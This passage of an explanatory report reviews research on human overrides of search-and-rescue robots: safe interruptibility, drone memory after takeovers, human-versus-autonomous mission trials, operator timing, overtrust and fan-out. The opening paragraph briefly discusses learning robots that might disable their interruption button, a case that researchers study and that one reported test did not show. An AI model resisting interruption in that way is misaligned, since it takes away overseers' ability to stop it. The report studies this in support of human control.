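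Orseau and Armstrong note that developers can train a robot first and make it interruptible afterwards. The difficulty arises when the robot keeps learning while people interrupt it. In one of Riedl and Harrison's tests, interruptions began only after training. The robot's score fell to 5,655, but it never disabled the button.

For now, the theory of safe interruptibility applies to how developers train rescue robots, not to what the robots do during rescues. The theory would matter if a manufacturer trained a robot in exercises where observers often stopped it, or retrained it on recordings of real missions.

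### Resuming with the wrong memory

An override can affect even a robot that isn't learning. Some navigation software has a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that it updates at every step to summarise what it has observed. This helps when the robot can't observe everything at once. During an override, the software keeps updating this memory, but with observations from a path that someone else has chosen.

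In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (October 2026), Conrad, Panda and colleagues tested how a simulated drone behaves after an interruption. The drone flew at a constant 1.5 metres per second across a 20-metre square with ten other moving aircraft. It could track only the nearest three, with noisy and sometimes missing data, and it received its destination's position for only half a second out of every 4.5 seconds. Software without memory succeeded in about 10 percent of flights, even with only three other aircraft.

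The researchers flew each scenario twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. In the main tests, the override lasted one or two seconds, and each setting had 500 pairs of flights. Some scripted supervisors steered sensibly around traffic, while others deliberately steered towards it. The researchers left out pairs with a crash during the override or in the next 1.5 seconds, to avoid attributing crashes to the software when the supervisor's steering had led to them.

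To separate the effect of the memory from that of the drone's changed position, the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an otherwise identical uninterrupted flight. The drone's position stayed the same, but collisions rose by 4.6 percent (probably percentage points). This is the study's best evidence that the memory itself causes some of the harm. The changed flight path also causes some, and the two effects reinforce each other because a bad steering command leads to new observations that disturb the memory further.

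One long override caused more lost missions than several short ones with the same total length. The researchers counted a mission as lost if the drone failed after an override but an identical drone succeeded without one. The share of lost missions was 48 percent with one two-second override, 37 percent with two one-second overrides and about 30 percent with four half-second ones. Resetting the drone's memory when it regained control made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information about the traffic. Freezing or hiding the drone's observations during the override didn't reliably help either.

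Telling the software about the override did help. Conrad and colleagues built three new versions that also received the action the software had just proposed and whether a supervisor had replaced it. One version fed this information into the same memory as the traffic data, one gave it a separate memory, and one used it to adjust the traffic data before they reached the memory. All three, like the standard version, were trained with overrides.

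| Override | Result | Standard software | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, at a set time | Collision after handback, but not in the twin flight | 15% | 4–6% |
| Scripted, at a set time | Lost mission | 23% | 7–14% |
| Scripted, increasingly likely as another aircraft came close | Lost mission | 47% | 24–38% |
| One human operator | Lost mission | 65% | 21–25% |

The new versions flew at least about as well as the standard one when nobody interrupted them. But when the supervisor stepped in every time another aircraft came within two metres, the version with a separate memory lost about 47 percent of its missions, hardly better than the standard software.

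These figures show which software copes better with overrides, but not whether overriding a drone is a good idea, because they include the flights that an override spoiled and exclude those it saved. The simulation was also two-dimensional, and the human test had a single operator and 40 interrupted flights per version.

The simulated drone could not stop in mid-air, either. A rescue drone that hovers during an override stays in place, so the override may disrupt its memory less, though nobody seems to have tested this. Until someone does, a team using such software should ask the manufacturer whether the software receives a signal when a person takes over. After a long takeover, the team should also have the drone hover briefly before it flies on near people. Cutting an override short to protect the drone's memory would be a mistake if someone is still in the way.

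## Do human interventions make search missions safer and more successful?

Researchers can only tell whether overriding robots is worthwhile overall by running whole missions with and without a person in control and counting everything that goes well or badly. The best field comparison of this kind, from 2022, used CSIRO's robots. Teams with an operator in control found somewhat more, largely because the robots in one unaided mission got stuck at a narrow gap. The study provides much weaker evidence that operators made the missions safer.

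### Twelve missions in Brisbane

For *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Nicole Robinson and colleagues used recordings of four 60-minute runs in natural caves in Queensland. CSIRO's team had staged the runs itself after the pandemic led to the cancellation of the Subterranean Challenge's cave round. Over the four hours, the operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes, mainly to get them to unexplored parts of the caves. The team found 16 of 44 hidden objects. The researchers credit two of these finds to the operators' directions, but each run scored four points, including the one in which the robots travelled least. There were no matching runs without an operator, so nobody knows what the robots would have found by themselves.

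The researchers then set up a controlled experiment at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. On each of three days, they rearranged the course with fences, barrels and barriers and hid 16 objects, including helmets, ropes, drills and one dummy survivor. Two operators took turns. Each first ran a 30-minute mission with full control of the robots, then watched the robots search the same course without help. Most missions used two tracked robots and one Spot, but one pair of missions used four robots.

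An operator in control could drive a robot, give it waypoints or change which area it explored. In the unaided missions, the operator could only check the robots' reports and submit the correct ones for scoring. Even these missions needed a person, because the detection software raised many false alarms.

| Measure | With human control | Robots unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
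| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a report | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking at a report to scoring it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

The paper reports that human control brought gains of 10.5 percent for objects, 10.6 percent for ground covered and 12.7 percent for distance, relative to the average of the two conditions. Relative to the unaided robots, which is the more usual comparison, the gains are 11.1, 11.2 and 13.6 percent.

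### Where the extra finds came from

The results for individual missions show that the advantage was very uneven.

| Course and operator | With human control | Robots unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |

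The unaided scores add up to 79. The published total of 81 seems to include two objects that the operator classified after one mission's half hour ended, although according to the paper's text these did not count. The real difference is therefore probably 11 objects, seven of which come from a single pair of missions.

In that pair's unaided mission, the robots struggled with a narrow gap beside a chair. One got through, but its software gave it no task on the far side, so it didn't continue. The operator thought driving it a little way past the chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. The team also lost one of its three robots for the last seven minutes. On the same course, the other unaided team found 14 objects, as many as either team with human control.

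Human control did better in three of the six pairs and tied in the other three. Even if it made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that all three untied pairs favoured the same side, so the scores alone are weak evidence. But a person could plausibly help a robot past a gap where its software has stalled.

The difference came partly from corrected reports, not only from better steering. Operators in control could correct the wrong position or label in a report, which the rules forbade in the unaided missions. After the first mission, one operator said he had corrected two objects this way and that this had earned at least one point.

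The extra finds were also all equipment, because every mission found its dummy survivor. With human control, the robots detected the dummy 54 seconds sooner on average, but the operators looked at the report 17 seconds later. That delay is due to one mission, in which a robot detected the dummy after 43 seconds but the operator didn't look at the report for another ten minutes. Without that mission and the unaided mission paired with it, operators in control looked at the report about half a minute sooner.

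### Why operators stepped in, and what it cost

The operators drove the robots by hand for an average of about two minutes per mission. The robots spent 70 percent of the mission time in directed autonomy.

In interviews, the operators said they stepped in mostly to save time. The robots sometimes searched every nook before moving on to a large unexplored area, when an operator could see from the map that the area mattered more. Operators also drove robots through tight gaps themselves, because the software took time to plan and limited the robots' speed. They sent second robots as backups. Once robots had searched a playground well enough, one operator kept them out of it because the ground was dangerous for them. Some reasons had less to do with the robots. One operator said he wanted to intervene more on a day when equipment trouble had put him in a bad mood, and the other mentioned "panic"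 as time ran out.

Intervening took the operators' attention away from everything else. One said, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". Both operators rated the missions they controlled as more mentally and physically demanding, with more effort and time pressure. This probably helps explain why they took longer to deal with reports.

The order of the missions may also have contributed. The mission with human control always came first, so by the unaided mission the operator had already seen many of the objects and could confirm them faster. The researchers also hadn't asked the operators to report quickly. A rescue team could have a second person read the reports, much as NIFTi had a specialist study the drone's video.

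Watching the unaided robots made the operators less inclined to intervene. In the first pair of missions, both teams found 15 objects, and the team with an operator in control detected its last one almost nine minutes sooner. In the last pair, both teams found all 16 objects, but the unaided robots detected their last one almost four minutes sooner.

### Two safety events against three

A safety observer followed each robot and could stop it if it was about to injure a person or damage itself or a building. Robinson and colleagues count two safety events with human control and three without. They report one stop per 563 minutes of robot time with human control and one per 371 minutes without, a 34 percent reduction in the rate of stops.

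Both intervals are about twice as long as they should be. Each condition had five missions with three robots and one with four, which makes 19 half-hour robot runs, or 570 minutes. The published figures come out exactly if the calculation starts from 1,140 minutes, the total for both conditions, and subtracts the time that robots spent stopped:

(1,140 − 13.2) / 2 = 563

(1,140 − 26.7) / 3 = 371

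If we start from 570 minutes, the intervals are 278 and 181 minutes. The percentage reduction hardly changes, but events were twice as frequent as the paper implies. The published intervals add up to about 37 hours of robot time, but the 12 missions had only 19. There were five events in those 19 hours, or about one every four hours.

More importantly, the reduction depends on a single event. Even if human control had no effect on safety, five events would split at least this favourably for it half the time. An experiment would need about 180 events to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of one third. At the Brisbane rate, that would take more than 400 missions.

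The result also depends on what counts as an event. With human control, an observer stopped one robot on a steep ramp before it could fall, and another robot fell into a ditch. In the unaided missions, one robot snagged on equipment, one pulled at a temporary fence, and a Spot fell over. The researchers counted the Spot's fall even though nobody pressed a stop button. They did not count an unaided robot that an observer stopped after it entered the staging area, because the area should have been closed off. An operator recalled an observer briefly stopping another unaided robot near some charging equipment, but the published table of stops does not include this incident.

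Excluding the Spot's fall, because nobody pressed stop, leaves two events in each condition. Including the fall and both uncounted stops gives two events with human control and five without. The second count looks much better for human control, but it covers only seven events.

The paper describes no event that put a person in danger. Everyone not involved in the experiment had left the course, so the people near the robots were mainly safety observers, who were there to watch them. The experiment therefore mostly measured damage to robots. That has some bearing on people's safety, since a robot that falls over could land on someone, but it doesn't show whether an operator would keep a robot away from a rescuer whose back was turned.

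The observers also did much of the protecting in both conditions. One operator said, "I really don't concentrate too much on the safety aspects of the robots", because he knew other people were watching them. Without observers, he would have had to look out for danger himself, which would have left less time for the search.

Human control can also cause accidents. An operator described an earlier cave run, outside the 12 missions, in which the operators didn't trust the robots' software, took over by hand, and damaged robots by rolling them over. The paper also cites Murphy and others, who attribute more than half of robot failures to the robots' operators. But after an unaided Spot walked into some grass and fell, an operator said he would have moved it away and might have prevented the fall.

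Operators who take over control probably prevent some accidents and cause others, and the Brisbane missions are too few to show which effect is larger. The missions also involved only two operators, who had each taken part in about 100 runs with this system. A firefighter with an hour's training might well cause more accidents and prevent fewer.

### Earlier studies in simulators

Fifteen years earlier, Wang and Lewis had compared the same arrangements in a simulator in *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR* (2007). They asked 14 people with no experience of controlling robots to use three ground robots to search a simulated building for victims. Each participant had 20 minutes to search each of two layouts, both containing 14 victims. In one session, the robots explored by themselves and avoided duplicating each other's work, while the participant could redirect or drive any of them.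 In the other, the robots moved only on command. Wang and Lewis also ran the robots 32 times without an operator.

The robots covered more ground when they could explore by themselves, whether or not a person was helping. But people found more victims, with a median of seven in one layout and eight in the other, compared with five for the robots alone. The software could not recognise victims, so Wang and Lewis counted a victim as found by the robots alone if it was on camera for at least two seconds and filled at least a ninth of a small video window. A participant could turn the camera or send a robot back for a better look.

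The study's summary states that teams combining human and robot control found more victims than manually controlled teams, but the evidence for this is thin (p = 0.088). The evidence that they searched more ground is much stronger (p < 0.004).

Participants who switched between robots more often found more victims. Switching frequency accounted for 54 percent of the variation in the number of victims found when the robots could explore by themselves, and 37 percent when they couldn't. Frequent switching may help because a robot that nobody is watching can drive past a victim, but people who are good at the task may also switch more often.

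Wang and Lewis did not compare safety. They mention simulated robots getting stuck or bumping into things and ending up with their cameras pointed at the ceiling, but don't report how often this happened in each condition.

Bartlett (2015), in *Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue*, had a person play the robot. Twenty pairs of participants searched a building in the video game Minecraft for coloured blocks that stood for survivors and hazards. The "robot" moved through the building, while the operator, who could not see the screen, had to record what was in each of 18 rooms on a partly wrong map.

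In half of the pairs, the "robot" acted only on the operator's explicit orders. In the other half, it planned its own search and acted on its own judgement. Teams could score up to 38 points. They gained points for recording rooms correctly and reaching survivors, and lost points for mistakes such as pressing the button on a hazard.

| Average result | "Robot" followed orders | "Robot" acted independently |
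|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 38 | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Rooms the operator recorded correctly, out of 18 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Operator's workload rating, out of 20 | 9.75 | 5.88 |
| Words the operator spoke | 938 | 231 |

The operator clearly had an easier job when the "robot" could make its own decisions. The difference in scores is less certain, because it was statistically significant only after Bartlett adjusted for five other measures, four of them from the same short test of spatial ability. A simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.18.

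The difference in rooms recorded was not significant either (p = 0.299). Even so, the summary of the published version, *Human-robot teaming in urban search and rescue* (Bartlett and Cooke, 2015), states that the intelligent robot gave operators better situational awareness. The independent "robots" had a copy of the map, which the obedient ones lacked, so some of their advantage may have come from the map.

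At best, the study shows what a robot with human-level judgement and language might add to a team. It provides little evidence about safety because the "robot" could not fall over or hit anyone, and most teams made too few mistakes for a useful comparison.

### The Triage Challenge

DARPA's Triage Challenge provides newer results on much harder courses. In autumn 2025, nine teams sent drones and ground robots into simulations of a plane crash and a night ambush in Perry, Georgia. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, the courses could include smoke, darkness, casualties under shallow rubble, walking wounded and live responders, so these robots faced moving people, unlike the robots in Brisbane. DARPA required full autonomy, so the scores don't measure what an operator would have added.

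A report on one casualty could earn up to 25 points before bonuses, five for the casualty's location and the rest for assessing their condition. These were the top five teams:

| Team | Night ambush | Plane crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 192 | 536 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 247 | 383 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 162 | 321 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 | 387 |

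DART won easily on the crash course but came fourth at night, when UAS-DTU more than doubled its crash-course score. With one scored run on each course, it's impossible to tell how much of this was due to ability and how much to luck. The University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that RoboScout won an award for finding the most casualties, although DART beat it on points. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* shows that DART also came first in 2024, with 92.5 points, but DARPA calculated the totals differently that year, so comparing the scores doesn't show how much the robots improved.

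The 2025 event was also the first in which medics worked with the teams' robots to identify casualties in real time. DARPA (2025) announced this without giving any results. Battelle, which developed DART, was one of four teams and says its system earned "high praise from medics". Battelle is describing its own system, and the praise doesn't establish whether the medics treated people sooner.

The scoring did not include emergency stops, collisions or how close robots came to casualties. DARPA's rules cover these separately, but there seem to be no published counts. Such counts would be particularly useful because the robots worked around people who moved and might not notice the robots.

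The finals took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. RoboScout, third in 2024 and second in 2025, won the $1.5 million grand prize using three Spots and drones it had built for the task. Violante describes a simulated tornado at an open-air market, with 54 casualties who were in collapsed buildings, basements and cars or walking around asking for help. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public scores from the finals, no counts of stops or collisions, and no measurements of how the medics did.

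Even the full scores would be hard to interpret. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, half of the main score in rounds where robots worked with medics was for how quickly and accurately the machines located and triaged casualties. Another 30 percent was for decisions about evacuation, and 20 percent was for the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time.

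If each measure runs from 0 to 100, the 15-point bonus for mostly autonomous operation is worth as much as raising that share from 10 to 85 percent. A team could therefore score higher than one whose operators intervened more and whose medics treated more people. DARPA's description also doesn't mention any rounds in which medics worked without robots, which would be needed to show how many more people they reached with the robots' help.

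## When do people step in too early, too late or not at all?

An operator's intervention helps a search mission only if it is well timed. Taking over too early may interrupt a robot that was about to free itself, and waiting too long may leave it overturned in a ditch. Researchers have mostly studied this timing in simulators and on test courses without casualties, so they know more about lost search time than about danger to people.

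### From noticing to acting

An operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act before it is too late. Noticing and understanding depend on situation awareness, which *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) divides into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator may see a hole in the floor on the robot's video without realising that the robot is about to cross it, or may realise this but wrongly expect the robot to stop.

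If the robot is 10 metres from the hole, moves at 1 metre per second and needs half a metre to stop, the operator has 9.5 seconds to notice the danger and command a stop. That may be enough with one robot, but an operator with several could spend all of that time watching the others. If they watch each robot for 10 seconds in turn and trouble starts at a random moment, the average delay before they look at the right robot is 2.5 seconds with two robots, 11 seconds with four and 40 seconds with ten. With four robots, about half the time they would look too late to keep the robot out of the hole.

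Understanding the problem also takes longer with more robots. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, break each interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part of the interaction time when one person controlled several robots. A better joystick would therefore save little time, but showing the robot's last task and why it stopped on the screen might save more.

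Time pressure makes it harder to decide whether to step in. An operator with a minute to spare can wait to see whether a stuck robot frees itself, but with ten seconds they have to guess. Stepping in also takes their attention off everything else, as it did in the Brisbane missions, and mode confusion can lead them to send the wrong command.

### Novices and experts in four tunnels

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues studied when people decide to step in (*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 2025). Their 27 participants were staff and PhD students at CSIRO and Monash University in Australia. Eleven were novices, 11 knew something about robotics or AI but had never used the study's simulator, and five were experienced.

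Each participant watched a tracked robot explore four simulated tunnels based on CSIRO's field missions. In three of them, the robot eventually got stuck in a narrow passage, at a dead end or near an obstacle after a slope. In the fourth, it failed to enter an unexplored tunnel. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same thing until they stepped in. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint.

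Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, measured from 10 seconds after the robot got stuck at the planned place. They tended to react to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall or returning to areas it had already covered. More experienced participants gave the robot longer to recover. One person in the middle group usually waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

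Novices also chose worse waypoints. Experienced participants directed the robot away from trouble, while in the first tunnel novices and the middle group sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. The robot did not cover significantly more or less ground after a novice intervened than it did alone (p = 0.13). It covered the most ground with experienced participants in three of the four tunnels.

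In the remaining tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants caught this mistake. The limit of one intervention probably made the result worse, because anyone who had already stepped in could not correct the robot later. A real operator could try again, so stepping in early may do less harm in practice than it did in the study.

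Novices were about as confident as experienced participants, rating their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average compared with 6.8. The middle group averaged 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants gave no usable rating. A team leader who picks an operator by asking who feels confident could therefore choose someone whose interventions don't help.

The statistics are weaker than they look because only five participants were experienced and the analysis appears to treat each person's four tunnels as independent results, which exaggerates the certainty. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.036 for the overall difference in ground covered between the groups, which is too high to be consistent with the p-values below 0.001 it reports for some pairs of groups. Experience plausibly helps, but the study can't show by how much. Participants were also classed by their experience with robotics and this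 simulator, not with rescue, so a veteran firefighter might well count as a novice.

There were no people in the tunnels for the robot to hit, so the only harm from stepping in early was lost search time. The study therefore doesn't support training operators to wait when somebody may be in the robot's way.

### When the robot asks for help

After the tunnel test, most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, and novices felt this most strongly. A robot that asks can get the attention of an operator who is looking elsewhere, but every request interrupts whatever the operator is doing.

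The simplest rule is for the robot to ask for help whenever it stops making progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared such a rule with one the robot's software had learned. The fixed rule triggered an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if the area it had explored did not grow in 10 seconds.

The researchers trained the other version by reinforcement learning on recordings of 134 simulated missions. The training rewarded exploration, gave a larger reward when a request led to a helpful intervention, and gave a penalty when the intervention brought no progress. The software learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person would help. It requested help mostly when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone and that the operator would respond usefully.

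Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Spot robot outdoors. Each had three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without requests, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned rule. They also had to keep checking photographs of objects the robot had detected.

| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
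| Requests for help | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from request to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload rating (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14 percent more ground with the learned rule than with the fixed rule, and 19 percent more than without requests. Both differences were statistically significant, as were the reductions in workload, but the difference in recovery time was not significant (p = 0.056).

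On average, the learned rule appears to have cut unsuccessful requests from about nine per session to four, but it also cut successful requests by about one. That is worthwhile if an unanswered problem only delays the robot. However, a request counted as successful if the robot made progress after the intervention, even if it would have recovered by itself. The researchers tested for this by replaying 40 situations in a simulator with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

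The requests may also have distracted people from the photographs. The published results don't include how quickly or accurately participants checked the photographs, so the full effect of the interruptions is unknown. Participants rated both kinds of request as about equally useful, and their trust in the robot hardly differed, so asking operators which version they preferred would not have shown which one worked better.

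Neither rule protects people from the robot. A robot driving smoothly towards someone half buried in dust is making good progress, so it will not signal for help. Participants in both studies also watched mainly for robots that stopped, slowed down or repeated their actions. Teams need a separate alarm for danger to people, and preferably a safety observer who can see the robot.

Operators may also stop responding to frequent warnings. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, reanalysed an experiment in which people guided a real robot through a slalom course while its reliability rose and fell. After each wrong turn, an audio message announced the number of errors so far. Only 39 of the 400 changes between autonomous and shared control followed a warning. Among people who responded to a warning, those who had received more warnings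 took longer to react. This is a correlation, and slow reactions may have led to the extra warnings, but it fits the common experience that people tune out repeated alarms.

### Trusting the robot too much

An operator who trusts a robot too much may not step in at all. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) defines overtrust as underestimating how likely a robot's recommendation is to be wrong, how much harm following it could cause, or both.

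The best-known experiment on this studied people escaping from a building rather than operators. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a room, and it guided half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot took some people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. A hidden researcher controlled it throughout.

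Once each participant was in the room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the participant had entered through. All 26 participants followed its directions. In some follow-up tests, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Even in the dark-room tests, most people did not take the safe route out through the door they had entered.

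People were probably less foolish than the experiment suggests. In the main test, the robot's route did lead to an exit, and some participants may have guessed that the emergency was staged. But obeying the robot in the follow-up with the dark room is hard to explain as a sensible choice, unless people thought they had to for the study.

Later evidence is mixed. In earlier virtual tests without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may make people trust a robot more, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it. But in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Alan Wagner, who worked on the smoke experiment, reports that only about 12 percent of people followed a physical robot in another research group's simulated evacuation. *Modeling Evacuee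 Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that people in simulations often follow the crowd instead of the robot.

Holbrook and Wagner's team has since tested this in virtual reality, where a robot gives participants bad advice during a simulated shooting. The team reports that people behave much as they did in the physical experiments, but gives no figures. In a separate test reported by UC Merced (2024), about two-thirds of people changed their minds about a simulated life-or-death decision when a robot disagreed with them. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. There seems to be no independent repeat of the smoke experiment with a physical robot, but these studies make it unlikely that the result was a fluke.

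Survivors and volunteers at a collapse might follow a robot in the same way, even if it is only driving off to recharge. A search robot that isn't meant to guide people out should make this clear with a sign or a spoken message.

The project behind the slalom experiment found that reducing operators' situation awareness increased their trust in the robot, according to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. In a collapsed building, dust and a weak video signal could therefore make an operator less likely to intervene when the robot most needs watching.

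### Too little trust, and orders that come too soon

In the slalom experiment reported in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), drops in reliability changed how often and when people switched modes, but people's trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance. In Kaniarasu and colleagues' reanalysis, people responded more slowly to a warning if the robot had become unreliable near the start.

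Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust while people were using the robot as well as afterwards. Trust lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability, so an operator who has just watched a robot fail may keep driving it by hand after the problem has gone. Questionnaires at the end of a run did not show the trust that people lost after early failures, and a team that only debriefs its operators afterwards could miss it too.

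People also divided control with the robot differently when they could see how confident it was, and this effect was independent of how much they trusted it. No one seems to have directly replicated the 2013 experiment, but the 2026 Spot study is consistent with it, since the robot's requests for help changed how missions went without measurably changing trust.

Even with reliable robots, an order can come too soon. In a swarm, many simple robots coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, and they need time to settle after each order. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square to find targets. Each robot took up the ordered direction with a random error, then averaged its direction with its neighbours' every two seconds until the group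 moved roughly together. A new order brought new errors, and the averaging had to start again. A swarm that takes 20 seconds to settle will never do so if its operator changes direction every 15 seconds.

Neglect benevolence is the idea that a swarm may do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while. Waiting to order the swarm to a new goal helps when the total time to reach it, including the wait, is shorter than if the operator had given the order immediately.

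Walker and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect. They compared sessions without a radio delay to sessions with a 10-second delay in each direction:

| Average per session | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Direction orders | 27.8 | 17.8 |
| Connectivity of the swarm (higher is better) | 0.084 | 0.111 |
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 |

People with the delay gave fewer orders, and their swarms stayed better connected, as the theory predicts. But they found fewer targets, presumably because the harm from steering with old information outweighed the benefit of waiting. The experiment had no group with a fast link that was told to wait, which would have separated the two effects.

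*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* later defined the idea formally. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, then tested people on a task that required a swarm to change from one shape to another. Giving the order immediately did not always produce the new shape soonest, and people learned to give it at close to the best time.

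Rescue teams are much smaller than these swarms, but something similar can happen when robots assign tasks by auction. If a commander redirects one robot, the others may need a few seconds to bid on the work it has dropped, and a second order before they finish could send two robots to the same task. The commander should usually let the team finish reassigning the work before giving another order, but should never delay an emergency stop.

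### How many robots can one person supervise?

Olsen and Wood estimate the limit, which they call fan-out, with a short formula:

FO = AT / IT

Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots one person can control at once. Activity time (AT) is how long a robot makes useful progress after an order, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person spends dealing with the robot. A car moves only while somebody is steering it, so its activity and interaction times are about equal and one person can't drive two at once. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup has a very high fan-out.

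Fan-out can be roughly estimated from the Spot study. With the learned rule, the robot asked for help about every 56 seconds and took 11 seconds to recover, which leaves 45 seconds of activity. If the operator was busy throughout each recovery, the fan-out is 45 / 11, or about 4. With the fixed rule, 21 seconds of activity and 14 seconds of recovery give a fan-out of 1.5 on the same assumption.

This estimate is too optimistic for a real team, because an operator with several robots also has to find the one that needs help and remember what it was doing. If that takes another 5 seconds, the interaction time rises to 16 seconds and the fan-out falls to 2.8, even with the learned rule. If the operator also spends half their time checking the robots' reports, the fan-out falls to 1.4.

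Several robots can also need help at the same time. The next table applies a standard queueing formula to the 45 seconds of activity and 16 seconds of help. It assumes that both times vary randomly around those averages (with an exponential distribution) and that the operator helps one robot at a time.

| Robots | Average number making progress | Average wait before the operator starts helping |
|---|---|---|
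| 1 | 0.7 | 0 s |
| 2 | 1.4 | 4 s |
| 3 | 1.9 | 10 s |
| 4 | 2.3 | 18 s |
| 6 | 2.7 | 39 s |

Going from four robots to six adds only 0.4 of a working robot and more than doubles the wait for help. Olsen and Wood call this levelling-off the "fan-out plateau". An 18-second wait is usually acceptable for a stuck robot, but not for a person in front of a moving one. An operator may therefore be able to keep more robots busy than they can supervise safely.

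Operators' beliefs about their robots lower the limit further. While developing their formula, Olsen and Wood found that people often redirected robots early to avoid trouble, and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In that study, two widely used fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the actual number fell further below the robots' potential as the operator's estimate got worse.

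In the example above, if the operator expects the robot to last only 20 seconds and gives it a new order that often, the fan-out drops from 2.8 to 20 / 16, or 1.25. If the operator expects it to last 90 seconds and doesn't check sooner, the robot is stuck for half that time.

People can supervise more robots in easier settings. Xu and colleagues asked six professional pilots to supervise up to 15 simulated drones through a mixed-reality headset. The drones flew planned routes around stable, mapped buildings. The pilots could manage 5 to 10 drones while still following what was happening. With more, they began to rely on alerts and react to problems after they arose.

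*GURU* (2026) describes DARPA field studies in which one person supervised 100 ground robots and drones, but that person's workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. Under US civil rules, one person can't fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. In rubble, robots often need help and each problem is different, so the practical number of robots per person is probably closer to the two or three in the worked example than to 100.

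### Which changes help?

The evidence is strongest for selective requests for help, because the Spot study tested them on a real robot and randomised the order of the sessions. The benefit may be smaller for experienced operators, few of whom took part in the study, or for teams where several robots request help at once. Three robots requesting help as often as Spot did would together produce a request every 19 seconds.

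When the radio link is slow, showing the operator where the robots will soon be helps. In a third set of sessions, Walker and colleagues kept the delay but projected each robot's position up to 20 seconds ahead. People found 18.9 targets on average, which recovered about two-thirds of the loss and did not differ significantly from the result without a delay. The simulated robots moved at constant speed over open ground, so their positions were easy to project. A robot slipping on loose bricks would be harder to predict, and a wrong projection could mislead its operator.

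Nagavalli and colleagues found that people timed their orders better when the display showed how far the swarm had settled. A rescue interface could similarly show whether the robots have finished reassigning their tasks, though nobody seems to have tested this with a rescue team.

Other changes rest mainly on users' opinions. In an early version of Xu and colleagues' interface, the view automatically turned towards, zoomed in on and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. Pilots lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced this with a gentler zoom. They did not measure whether the change led to better interventions.

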